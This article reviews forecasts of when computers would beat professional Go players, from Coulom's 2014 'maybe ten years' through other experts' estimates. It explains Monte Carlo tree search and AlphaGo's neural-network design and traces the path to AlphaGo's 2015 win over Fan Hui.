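# The "ten years away" forecasts for computer Go and AlphaGo's early win

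## Computer Go in 2014 and Rémi Coulom's ten-year estimate

Computer Go is the branch of artificial intelligence that develops programs to play the board game Go. By 2014 programs had long since overtaken the best humans at chess and checkers, but the strongest Go programs could beat professional players only with a large head start. One of the strongest was Crazy Stone, written by the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom. On 21 March 2014 it beat Norimoto Yoda, a Japanese professional of the highest rank, after Yoda let it place four extra stones on the board before play began. Alan Levinovitz, who was covering the event for *Wired*, asked Coulom after the match when a machine would win without the extra stones. Coulom said "maybe ten years", but added that he did not like to make predictions.

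Levinovitz's article, "The Mystery of Go, the Ancient Game That Computers Still Can't Win", came out on 12 May 2014, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"* (2014). Seventeen months later AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat a professional without any head start, and five months after that it beat one of the best players in the world. People still discuss Coulom's hedged remark in the article because it missed by so much.

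### The game, its ranks and its handicaps

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent captures them by surrounding them so that they touch no empty point. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Beginners often start on a 9 by 9 grid, and programs became good at that size first.

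Strong Go players hold dan ranks. Amateur dan ranks run from 1 to about 7, and professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9. An amateur 6 dan is normally weaker than a professional 1 dan. Adjacent amateur ranks differ by roughly one handicap stone, while the whole professional scale covers only a few stones.

Handicap stones are extra stones that the weaker player puts down before the game starts. The number needed to make the game close measures the gap between the players, and a game without them is an even game. Four stones is a large handicap, but only an already very strong amateur could hope to beat a professional with it, according to *Man vs. Machine*, codecentric's preview of a 2014 match that the German software company sponsored. Crazy Stone's win over Yoda therefore put it among the strong amateurs, well below Yoda.

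### Why chess methods failed

In *Go-bot, go* (July 2014), Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, three researchers with long experience of game programs, described the standard method for computer chess. A program lists every legal move, every reply and every reply to the reply, as far ahead as the hardware allows. It skips lines that plainly involve bad play and scores the position at the end of each branch, mostly by adding up the value of the pieces. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov this way in 1997.

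Listing every possible sequence of moves takes far more computation in Go than in chess. A player has about 35 possible moves per turn in chess and about 250 in Go, according to Big Think's summary of the *Wired* article. That makes about 1.5 million possible four-move sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Go games also last several times as long.

Judging the value of a position was a worse problem than the number of moves. A queen is worth more than a pawn almost anywhere on the board, but all Go stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive a fight that may end a hundred moves later. Coulom's 2006 paper *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* supports this ranking with the example of 9 by 9 Go, which has fewer legal positions than chess and a similar number of moves per turn. Chess methods had nevertheless failed to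 produce a 9 by 9 program stronger than experienced humans. One reason the paper gives is that a chess program can stop searching when a position is quiet, with no capture pending, while most Go positions never become quiet in that sense.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Programmers got around the scoring problem by not scoring unfinished positions. A finished game of Go has a clear winner, so a program can play random legal moves for both sides until the end, record who won, and repeat. Researchers call each random game a playout. If 73 percent of the playouts after one move end in a win and 54 percent after another, the first move looks better. Brügmann wrote the first Go program of this kind in 1993, and people did not take it seriously, as Coulom (2009) recalled in *The Monte-Carlo Revolution in Go*.

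Plain random sampling is slow. Coulom estimates in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* that measuring a single move's winning rate to within about 0.01 takes some 10,000 playouts. Sampling can also badly overrate a move that loses to one precise reply, because a simulated opponent playing at random seldom finds that reply.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) deals with both by giving more playouts to the moves that are doing well, and by applying the same rule to the opponent's replies. Coulom's slides choose the move for the next playout using the score W/N + c·√(ln t / N), where W is the move's number of wins, N its number of playouts, t the total number of playouts for all moves, and c a constant. The first term raises the score of moves with a high win rate, and the second raises the score of moves that the program has hardly tried.

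Suppose that after 30 playouts move A has won 9 of 15, move B 3 of 9 and move C 2 of 6. With c set to 1, the scores are 1.08 for A, 0.95 for B and 1.09 for C. Schaeffer and colleagues divide what happens next into four steps:

1. **Tree descent.** The program picks the move with the highest score. Here that is C, narrowly, even though A wins far more often. If the program has already stored replies to C, it chooses among those in the same manner, and so on down to the edge of the stored tree.
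2. **Simulation.** From there it plays random moves for both sides to the end of the game.
3. **Evaluation and back propagation.** Say the playout ends in a loss. The record of C becomes 2 wins in 7, and the program updates every other position on the path as well. It then throws the random moves away and keeps only the result.
4. **Tree expansion.** The program adds one new position to the stored tree.

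On the next round, C's score falls to 0.99, so A, at 1.08, gets the playout. Over many thousands of rounds, a strong reply to a bad move gets more and more of the playouts, and the bad move's winning rate falls. When time runs out, the program usually chooses the move with the most wins, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 playouts is more reliable evidence of a good move than 7 wins in 10.

Coulom presented his method at a conference in Turin in May 2006. Earlier programs had either run an ordinary chess-style search and used playouts only at the ends of the branches, or permanently discarded moves after a few poor results. Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, updated its tree after every playout and always left each move some chance of being tried again. Its selection formula was based on the probability that a move was better than the current favourite. As playouts accumulated, the value of a position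 shifted from the average over all its moves toward the value of the best one. Coulom (2006) reported in the published version of the paper that Crazy Stone won the 9 by 9 gold medal at the 11th Computer Olympiad.

Coulom did not expect the method to carry over directly to the full 19 by 19 board. At the end of the paper, he wrote that a global tree search "does not seem reasonable" at that size. A year later MoGo, another Monte Carlo program, beat the classical programs on the full board.

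### The results behind the estimate

MCTS programs then began to beat professionals with smaller and smaller handicaps. The 2008 wins below are from Coulom's 2009 slides, and the later ones are from computer-go.info, which lists games between humans and programs.

| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 9 dan | 9 |
| September 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 8 |
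| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 |
| July 2010 | Zen | Ping-Chiang Chou, 4 dan | 6 |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 |

These are single games played on very different hardware, so any one row is weak evidence. But the handicap fell from nine stones to four in under four years, then stayed at four for the next two. Four stones was also about the smallest handicap with which a program could win. Zen, Crazy Stone's Japanese rival, received four stones against Ishida and Yoda and lost both games.

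Crazy Stone beat Yoda by 2.5 points, but the game was less close than that. With only three small moves left, the program was ten points ahead on the board, and it then lost seven by playing inside its own territory, according to the University of Alberta's *Densei-sen, Chofu, Japan 2014* (2014). MCTS chooses moves by how often they lead to a win, regardless of the margin, so it does not avoid giving up points when it would win anyway.

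In the autumn, Crazy Stone played a best-of-five match without handicap against Franz-Josef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan and eleven times German champion, who won 3–1 (Althöfer and Snatzke, 2014). Before the match, Coulom told codecentric (2014) that he expected to lose 3–0. Coulom (2014) wrote in the forum thread *How many chess programmers are turning to Go?* that he had planned to use a 20-core machine that ran 40,000 playouts a second but had to use his six-core desktop, and that Crazy Stone's win in the first game surprised him.

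Crazy Stone would probably have lost the match even on better hardware. It lost the second and fourth games because its playouts misjudged whether a large group of stones would live or die. Coulom said in codecentric's (2014) interview after the match that it would have played badly in the fourth game "even with 1000 times more CPU power". If the random moves in the playouts keep getting a local fight wrong, running more playouts only repeats the mistake. He had made progress before by adding patterns of good local play, but no set of patterns could cover every fight. Programs needed to adapt their playouts to the current position, and the known methods did not yet work well enough. He said the top programs had made no progress for almost two years.

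The interviewer also asked how much longer professionals would last. "I have no idea," Coulom answered. He added that once somebody found a good solution to the playout problem, "unbeatable programs may come very fast." This forecast, made about seven months after his famous ten-year estimate, is the better of the two. Although it gives no date, it makes the timing depend on a single missing idea and allows for sudden progress.

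Schaeffer and colleagues, whose group at the University of Alberta had developed the program Fuego, also wrote that progress had been slower over the past few years, after the rapid gains that followed the first use of Monte Carlo methods around 2005. Fuego had beaten a top professional in an even game on the 9 by 9 board in 2009. They still believed that with more refinement and "a dash of knowledge" in the random moves, programs would "eventually" play as well as the human grandmasters, but they didn't estimate how many years this would take.

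Coulom didn't explain his ten-year estimate to Levinovitz, so his reasoning can only be inferred. If progress had continued at its rate from August 2008 to March 2012, the last four handicap stones would have been eliminated by early 2015. But the next two years gave no reason to expect that they would ever be eliminated. Coulom knew exactly which problem he couldn't solve, and his estimate looks like a compromise between these two projections.

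### From "maybe ten years" to "at least a decade"

Big Think soon dropped the hedge. Its summary of the *Wired* article, written while humans were still ahead, credited the forecast to "experts" and put computer dominance "at least 10 years out". When DeepMind announced AlphaGo's first victory on 27 January 2016, Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, wrote that experts had predicted "at least another 10 years" before a computer could beat one of the elite professionals. They named no experts, so we can only guess whether they meant Coulom. In the abstract of the accompanying *Nature* paper, DeepMind's researchers called the win "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away".

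The predicted event changed too. Levinovitz had asked his question just after a game against a 9 dan, and Silver and Hassabis also referred to elite players. The *Nature* abstract describes the defeat of "a human professional player", an easier target. AlphaGo's opponent in that first match, Fan Hui, was a professional 2 dan.

Other people remembered a similar mood. The Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) said that most AI researchers had expected to wait close to a decade. A commentator on the Fan Hui match told Scientific American that the feeling among Go players had been "another 10 years or so". According to codecentric (2017), the mathematician Ingo Althöfer proposed the Dickhut match as the first of a yearly series because he wanted to document an advance to professional level that people expected to be "long and slow". So DeepMind probably did not invent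 a consensus from one quotation. But all three recollections date from after the news broke, and the surprise may have influenced them. Specialists had also not all made the same forecast beforehand. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, had predicted in 2007 that a machine would beat the best players within ten years.

Taken literally, Coulom's estimate meant that a program would first beat a top professional in an even game on the full board in about March 2024. He didn't specify whether the program had to win one game or a whole match, or who counted as a top professional. Whether Fan Hui counted when AlphaGo beat him is debatable, but Lee Sedol clearly did, and AlphaGo beat him in March 2016, eight years earlier than Coulom had estimated.

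How badly the forecast missed depends on which version is used. "At least ten years", taken literally, rules out a win in 2016. "Maybe ten years" is naturally read as an even chance of a win within ten years. If the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year, that implies about a 13 percent chance of a win in the first two years.

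## Other forecasts, from a hundred years to less than five

Forecasts from between 1997 and 2015 ranged from about a year to a century, with Coulom's "maybe ten years" near the middle. Some forecasters did a calculation and others relied on intuition, and they did not all mean the same thing by a computer winning at Go.

### A century

In July 1997, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a fan of Go, guessed that computers might need a hundred years to beat humans at the game, "maybe even longer". Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov less than three months earlier. Hut's reason, given in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), was that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months. According to the article, a Go computer as fast as Deep Blue would take a year and a half over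 a single move if it looked 14 moves ahead. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest programs, The Many Faces of Go, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go". He had instead given his program about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, so that it considered only five or ten moves a turn.

Hut argued from how weak the programs were and left out how fast they were improving, though there was already some evidence on that. The Ing foundation in Taiwan ran a contest for Go programs, and the winner then played talented young humans with a large handicap. At the end of 1997 the program Handtalk took 11 stones against three of them and won two of the games. Nick Wedd, who keeps the list of games at computer-go.info, calculates in *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* that this made Handtalk about 6 kyu, 14 stones weaker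 than the best professionals. (Kyu are the ranks below 1 dan, and higher numbers are weaker.) Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that programs in the Ing games improved by slightly less than a stone a year. At that rate, programs would have made up the 14 stones sometime between 2012 and 2015. This estimate is much more accurate than a century, but nobody should have been confident in it, since the handicap once fell by four stones in a year and at another time didn't change for three years.

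Fifteen years after Hut's guess, a room full of computer scientists also seemed to think success at computer Go was a long way off. In June 2012, the Association for Computing Machinery held a meeting for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, which some 33 Turing Award winners were due to attend. During a panel, someone asked Ken Thompson, the inventor of Unix and a pioneer of computer chess, about computers and Go. People in the room then voted by show of hands on how long it would take, starting at 90 years and coming down in tens. Hands went up at several points, including a fair number at ten years. Only one man said less than ten, and people laughed, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than four years later.

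This is a good story but weak evidence. Thompson had just described a computer chess championship around 1980 where the participants predicted when a machine would beat the world champion. He said everyone except him had been far too optimistic. (His own date, 2011, was 14 years too late.) After that, anyone who raised a hand for an early date was publicly disagreeing with the chess expert on the stage.

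The question was also confusing. Some people seem to have taken "50 years" to mean within 50 years, and others about 50 years from now. Someone who expected a win in eight years might have raised a hand at "ten" and thought that answered the question. Counting down from a high number may have pushed the answers up. Many people never raised a hand, and the audience included plenty of non-laureates, so we can't tell from the vote what 33 Turing Award winners thought.

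### Hearn's 32 years

Bob Hearn, a researcher at Dartmouth College, got a date from arithmetic. In August 2008, when MoGo beat Kim Myungwan with nine stones, one of MoGo's programmers mentioned how the program's strength grew with computing power. Hearn posted the resulting calculation to the computer-go mailing list in 2009 and asked people to tell him where it was wrong:

1. With twice the computing power, MoGo won 63 percent of its games against the version without it.
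2. A 63 percent win rate is worth about half a handicap stone, so a full stone takes two doublings, or four times the computing power.
3. Under Moore's law, computing power doubles about every two years, so a stone takes four years.
4. Kim thought the game would have been hard for him at eight stones. Eight stones at four years each is 32 years.

That gives 2040 for a program as strong as Kim, running on a supercomputer like the one MoGo had used. Hearn pointed out that two of his assumptions were weak. He had assumed, optimistically, that each doubling would still be worth half a stone and, pessimistically, that nobody would improve the Monte Carlo method.

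The forecast failed because of its second assumption. At Hearn's rate, programs should have gained less than one stone between August 2008 and March 2012, but they gained about five. Programmers had made the search much better. Better hardware can't explain the gain, because MoGo had played on a supercomputer, while Zen reached 5 dan on the Go server KGS in 2011 with six ordinary PCs.

The first assumption was also wrong, but correcting it would have made the forecast worse. Grace collected tests of several Go programs in which each doubling of computing power added less strength than the one before. With hardware improvements alone, the program would have arrived even later than 2040.

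Hearn called his own estimate of 32 years "surprisingly long" and said ten seemed intuitively reasonable, but he guessed that better algorithms would shorten the wait by only about a decade. Fotland expected serious algorithmic improvements. Another member of the list agreed and thought programs could reach professional level within 20 years. Grace later estimated that hardware accounted for about half of the progress in Go. If software contributes as much as hardware, Hearn's 32 years become 16, which moves his date to 2024, the same as Coulom's.

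### The programs' ranks on KGS

KGS gives every regular player a rank based on results against other users. Programs could play there too, so their ranks are a better record of their strength than occasional exhibition games. *Forty-sixth KGS Computer Go Tournament* reports that Zen first appeared on the server in March 2009 and quickly reached 1 dan on a four-core machine. The best sources for the later ranks are two threads by yoyoma on the Go forum Life in 19x19, *Computers reach 5d on KGS* and *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012).

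| Date | Highest steady rank of a program on KGS |
|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 1 dan |
| August 2010 | 3 dan |
| June 2011 | 5 dan |
| March 2012 | 6 dan |
| January 2016 | 7 dan |

All the ranks in the table are for versions of Zen. Crazy Stone reached 5 dan slightly earlier, but soon fell back to 4 dan. The early rise looks a little steeper in the table than it was, because the version that reached 5 and 6 dan ran on a cluster and played at 15 seconds a move. Programs do better in fast games, and Zen was about a stone weaker when both sides had more time. Grace found that the ordinary version of Zen improved by close to one dan a year from 2009 to 2013, about the average rate for Go programs over the previous three decades.

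After March 2012 the rise stopped. When Zen reached 6 dan, yoyoma asked the forum how long a program would need to hold 7 dan, and 22 of the 27 voters said less than two years. It took almost four years, and nobody had chosen the option for between three and five. Zen held 7 dan on 28 January 2016, the day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's first win. Zen's developers had reportedly added neural networks by then.

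So Go players who trusted the trend in 2012 expected the next rank much too soon, but most of those who guessed when a program would beat professionals put it too late. In *Provocative Question*, a thread from the same month, Althöfer recalled that several programmers had told him in 2010 and 2011 that Monte Carlo search would soon reach its limit. He had believed them, but Zen's wins over Takemiya made him doubt it. In hindsight, the programmers were right that there was a limit but set it a little too low.

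### Ten years, whatever the year

The best early forecast came from Feng-hsiung Hsu, the Deep Blue engineer. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he wrote that a Go machine of world-champion level "can be built within 10 years", using the same brute-force search as Deep Blue. He knew such forecasts had been wrong before. His article opens with the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1957 that computers would surpass humans at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

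Hsu answered both of the standard objections. The first was that Go has too many possible moves. A technique called alpha-beta pruning lets a chess program stop examining a move as soon as it finds that another is better. This reduces the effective number of moves per turn to about its square root, from 38 to about 6 in chess. A newer technique has the program test what would happen if it skipped its turn, and drop the line if it would still be well ahead. Hsu estimated that the two techniques together reduce the number to about its fourth root, which for Go's 200 moves is about 4. A Go program searching no faster than Deep Blue could then look 12 moves ahead.

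The second objection was that Go positions are hard to score. Working out whether one group of stones will live can require searching up to a million positions, and a typical game may have more than ten such groups, which affect one another. Hsu proposed storing the result of each local fight and reusing it until a nearby move changed something. He thought scoring a whole position might then require searching a million positions at most. To handle that, he counted on a million-fold increase in speed: a factor of 100 from a modern chip, at least another 100 from running 480 of them together, and a further 100 from ten years of Moore's law.

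AlphaGo won within Hsu's ten years, but it used Monte Carlo search and neural networks, so the date gives his argument little support. Hsu noticed that leading Go programmers were dismissing search just as chess programmers once had. He correctly expected more computing power to matter, but was wrong about what kind of search would use it well.

Many others said ten years with less argument. A forum member wrote "maybe 10 years" in 2011, when Zen reached 5 dan. In Althöfer's thread in March 2012, another member guessed that a program would first beat a professional in an even game in ten years. One player thought professionals might need a small handicap against programs in about five years. A third member gave no date but correctly identified the obstacle to a strong professional level. Monte Carlo programs had no good way to judge a position, so this member thought a new approach would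 be required.

In a table of game programs in *Superintelligence*, a book about the risks of advanced AI, Bostrom (2014) listed Zen at 6 dan in fast games as of 2012 and wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year. If they continued at that rate, he wrote, they might beat the world champion "in about a decade".

At one dan a year, the wait should seemingly have been shorter than a decade. Wedd counts a professional rank as a third of a stone, which puts a professional 9 dan only three stones above an amateur 6 dan. Starting from 2012, one stone a year gives 2015. Zen's ranks were for fast games, so the date should perhaps be a year or two later. Bostrom doesn't show his working, but he may have used a good measure of progress and overestimated the distance by counting every professional dan as a full year. Going from amateur 6 dan to 7 dan and then through all nine professional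 ranks takes ten steps, which would explain the decade.

In a 2015 poll on the Go forum Life in 19x19, the most common forecast was still ten years. The poll, *when do you think computers 9 dan?* (phillip1882, 2015), opened in June and closed on 3 October, two days before AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui began. Of 21 voters, eight chose 2025, six chose 2030 and four chose 2035 or later. The other three chose 2020, the earliest date offered.

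Two members' comments described the situation better than a vote for any single year could. One argued that computer Go had always advanced by jumps. Programs built from rules had reached about 6 kyu, the first Monte Carlo programs soon reached about 1 kyu, and years of tuning took them to 6 dan. The member thought the next jump might come from a neural network that suggested a few good moves, with Monte Carlo search choosing between them, and called the date unpredictable. Another member said 2030 if a breakthrough came soon and 2100 if it didn't.

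People predicted in 2009, 2011, 2012, 2014 and 2015 that a win was ten years away. The programs became several stones stronger over that time, but the expected win stayed just as far away. Bostrom observes the same pattern in AI as a whole, where the expected arrival of machines with general intelligence had receded by one year per year since the 1940s. For many Go players and programmers, "ten years" probably meant that they expected a win eventually but couldn't yet see how it would happen.

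### Five years or less

A few people expected it sooner. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in the programs' strength and projected that they would pass the best humans in about four years, in 2015. Measured by AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in 2016, he was a year early. If he had repeated the exercise in 2014, the slowdown in the programs' progress would probably have given him a later date, so his accuracy was partly due to when he made the forecast.

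Michael Bowling, who led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, gave a maximum of five years when the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage asked him at a conference in early 2015. Alex Champandard, a specialist in AI for games, said that experts at a gathering around the same time generally agreed that Google or another company could speed up progress in Go with a concerted effort. This view included no date, but trend forecasts had left out the possible effect of such an effort. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written nearly all the programs behind the trend.

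The shortest forecast came from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, and is known only second-hand. In *Go and AI*, on Life in 19x19, Matthews reported Hassabis's forecast that Go would be a solved problem for AI "by about 2016". When others objected that nobody could solve Go in the mathematical sense, Matthews said that the wording was his own and that he was sure Hassabis had meant the level Deep Blue reached in chess. He added that the only clear prediction was of dramatic progress. If the report is accurate, Hassabis was almost exactly right, but he was also running the company that built the program, so he could see its results and decide how much to spend on it.

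Bowling and the experts Champandard met could also draw on evidence that Coulom lacked. According to Wedd, Go programmers began trying deep neural networks late in 2014, with very good results. In the *Go and AI* thread, a member was already explaining how a network could pick candidate moves for Monte Carlo search, and said that people had lately been claiming computers would win within a few years. Coulom made his estimate in the spring of 2014, before any of this, so he had more excuse for saying ten years than someone forecasting in 2015.

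### Which win, and who said so beforehand

The forecasts also differ in what would have made them come true.

| Forecaster | Event | Expected date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut, 1997 | A computer beats humans | 2097 or later | Newspaper interview |
| Hsu, 2007 | World-champion level | By 2017 | His own article |
| Hearn, 2009 | As strong as Kim Myungwan | 2040 | His own post |
| Yamashita, 2011 | Better than the best humans | About 2015 | His own extrapolation |
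| Bostrom, 2014 | Beats the world champion | About 2024 | His own book |
| Bowling, 2015 | Better than any human | By 2020 | Someone else, after the win |
| Hassabis, by 2015 | Deep Blue's level in chess | About 2016 | Someone else, before the win |
| Forum poll, 2015 | "9 dan" | 2025 (most votes) | Votes cast before the win |

Hearn was unusual in asking separately when a computer would beat any professional in an even game and when it would routinely beat the best ones. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol in March 2016. It beat the top-ranked player in May 2017, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. The choice of event changes the date by at most 19 months. That difference determines whether Yamashita's forecast was exactly right or two years early, but it matters little for Bostrom's and not at all for Hut's.

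People had reason to expect a longer gap between AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui and a win over a top player. After the Fan Hui match, Schaeffer told *Nature* that Deep Blue had started regularly beating grandmasters in 1989 but took eight more years to beat Kasparov. He thought AlphaGo might reach the top within a year or two, but he would have bet on Lee Sedol in March. In Go, though, a program that can beat the weakest professionals is already within about three stones of the strongest.

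The event in the forum's poll was the most vaguely defined. The first person to reply pointed out that the meaning of "9 dan" depends on the server, and another member noted that ranks were much easier to get on Tygem than on KGS. Some voters may have been thinking of a strong amateur and others of a champion.

Most of these forecasts were on record before anyone outside DeepMind knew about AlphaGo. Bowling's forecast and Champandard's account were recorded later, as was the recollection of Toby Manning, the referee of the Fan Hui match, that Go players felt success was ten years away. Manning had expected Fan to win, and Brundage published Bowling's answer while arguing that AlphaGo's win was less sudden than it seemed. Bowling's and Manning's recollections may both be accurate, but each suits the point its teller was making, and a forecast dated before October 2015 deserves more weight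 than either.

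## How AlphaGo beat Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In the spring of 2014, Go programmers were missing an idea from image recognition, where deep neural networks had brought large gains since 2012. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the numbers in those calculations until the output matches known examples. For Go, the input can be the board, treated as a 19 by 19 image, and the output can be the probability that a strong human would play at each point.

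### Networks that predict moves

Two groups published networks of this kind in December 2014, seven months after the *Wired* article. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained theirs in about four days on a single graphics card. It picked the expert's move in 44.4 percent of positions from KGS games and 41.1 percent from professional games, up from earlier bests of 40.9 and 36.9 percent. Playing its first choice every time, with no search, it won 85 to 91 percent of its games against GNU Go, a program that predates Monte Carlo search, and 12 to 14 percent against Fuego. That put it at about 4 or 5 kyu, far below Zen and Crazy Stone. Clark and Storkey suggested running such a network alongside MCTS to pick out the moves worth examining, and thought the combination could surpass existing programs.

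*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014), a paper written mostly by Google researchers, described a bigger network, with 12 layers, that predicted the expert's move 55 percent of the time. Aja Huang, a co-author and amateur 6 dan, scored about 52 percent on a sample of the same positions. Larger networks played much better. The smallest beat GNU Go in 3 percent of games and the largest in 97 percent. Against Pachi, a strong MCTS program, the large network won 47 percent of games when Pachi ran 10,000 playouts a move and 11 percent when it ran 100,000. The expert's move was among the network's ten highest-ranked moves 94 percent of the time, so a search could ignore most of the 250 or so legal moves and seldom miss the expert's.

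Anyone who read these two papers had good reason to move an estimate made the previous spring to an earlier date. Most people either had not seen the papers or did not change their estimates. The following summer, most voters in the Life in 19x19 poll still chose 2025 or later.

Facebook also had a Go program, whose first version, darkforest, appeared on KGS in August 2015. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) described the work that November. Later versions were trained to predict the next three moves instead of one. By early 2016 the networks picked the right move about 57 percent of the time, and the best one held a 3 dan rank on KGS without search. With MCTS added, it held 5 dan and came third in the January KGS tournament. It would have come first, but a fault in its time management made it lose a won game against Zen. In December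 2015 Coulom called Facebook's results "very spectacular" and said that this kind of hybrid would ultimately solve the problem. AlphaGo, also a hybrid, had secretly beaten Fan Hui two months earlier.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) explains how DeepMind built AlphaGo. DeepMind first trained a policy network, which suggests likely good moves, on about 28 million positions from KGS games by players of 6 dan and above. Training took three weeks on 50 graphics processors. The network picked the human's move 57 percent of the time, no better than Facebook's network. DeepMind also trained a much cruder move-picker for the playouts, which matched the human's move only 24 percent of the time but ran 1,500 times faster.

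A network trained to imitate humans also learns their mistakes, and its training doesn't reward winning. DeepMind therefore had a copy of the policy network play about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. Training made the winner's moves slightly more likely and the loser's slightly less likely. After a day, the new network won more than 80 percent of its games against the original. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 playouts a move.

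The third network was the value network, which estimates who will win from a position. Chess programs had always had a way to do this, but Go programs had lacked one. DeepMind first trained the network on human games, but this failed because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on positions from its training and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on one position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. A single evaluation by this network was nearly as accurate as a set of playouts in which the strong policy network chose every move, and it needed 15,000 times less computation.

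During a game, AlphaGo ran a tree search like Crazy Stone's, but its networks changed two parts of the search. On the way down the tree, it picked the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the move's average result so far, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the move's probability from the policy network and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. A move with a probability of 40 percent starts with eight times the bonus of a 5 percent move. If the search tries the first move seven times and never tries the second, their bonuses become equal.

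At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo estimates the position's value in two ways. The value network gives a number v between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win), and one fast playout gives a result z of −1 or +1. AlphaGo combines them as (1 − λ)v + λz, with λ set to 0.5. If the value network gives +0.4 and the playout ends in a loss, the position scores −0.3. The program then updates the tree with that score, as ordinary MCTS does with a playout's result.

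The policy network trained on human games guided AlphaGo's search better than the stronger network trained through self-play. Silver and colleagues think this is because humans consider a more varied set of moves. The self-play network was still useful, because training on its games produced a better value network.

Coulom had said in 2014 that programs needed playouts that adapted to the position. AlphaGo's playouts did this a little, by reusing moves from the search tree in similar places, but they contained less hand-coded Go knowledge than those of the best existing programs. DeepMind compensated for bad playouts mainly by also using the value network to evaluate positions.

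### Strength and hardware

Silver and colleagues measured how much each part of AlphaGo contributed by removing it and playing the resulting programs against one another. They rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79 percent of games, roughly the advantage of one amateur dan.

| Program, at about 5 seconds a move | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo on one machine | 2,890 |
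| AlphaGo without the value network | 2,416 |
| AlphaGo without playouts | 2,177 |
| AlphaGo without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 |
| Zen | 1,888 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| AlphaGo's search with neither network | 1,457 |

Without either network, AlphaGo was about two dan weaker than Crazy Stone, so DeepMind hadn't simply written a better program of the old kind. Adding both networks raised its rating by more than 1,400 points. When DeepMind removed each of three components in turn, removing the value network weakened AlphaGo the least, but still by about two dan.

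Running on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. When it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it won 77 percent of games against Crazy Stone and 86 percent against Zen. The stones were worth slightly less than usual because AlphaGo, playing White, kept the 7.5 points that White normally gets only in an even game. Even so, four stones was the handicap Crazy Stone had needed against Yoda.

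The version that played Fan Hui ran on many machines, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. It had a rating of 3,140 and won 77 percent of its games against the single-machine version. DeepMind also tested a larger configuration, with 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, which rated only 28 points higher.

### The match against Fan Hui

Fan Hui, the European champion, played AlphaGo in private at DeepMind's London office from 5 to 9 October 2015. Each day they played one formal game, with an hour per player plus extra time, and one informal game at 30 seconds a move. Fan had chosen the time limits, and both sides had agreed that only the formal games would count. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0, the first by 2.5 points and the others when Fan resigned. Fan won two of the five informal games, on the first and last days.

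Fan had expected to win. He told *Nature*, in an article that *Scientific American* reprinted, that he changed his strategy after the first game to fight more, but that the program was "very strong and stable, it seems like a wall".

*Nature* received DeepMind's paper on 11 November and accepted it on 5 January, and DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016. The Fan Hui match had ended almost four months before the announcement, and in that time outsiders were forecasting an event that had already happened. On 22 December the forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015). Its users put the chance at 30 percent before the announcement and 90 percent after it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). They weren't certain even then, partly because they disagreed about whether the Fan Hui match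 was official enough to count. A 30 percent chance every year would mean even odds of a win within two years, so these forecasters already expected a win much sooner than "ten years away".

### Forecasts for the match against Lee Sedol

DeepMind announced at the same time that AlphaGo would play Lee Sedol in March, six weeks later. Anyone could now study the Fan Hui games and the program's design, but most forecasts still favoured Lee.

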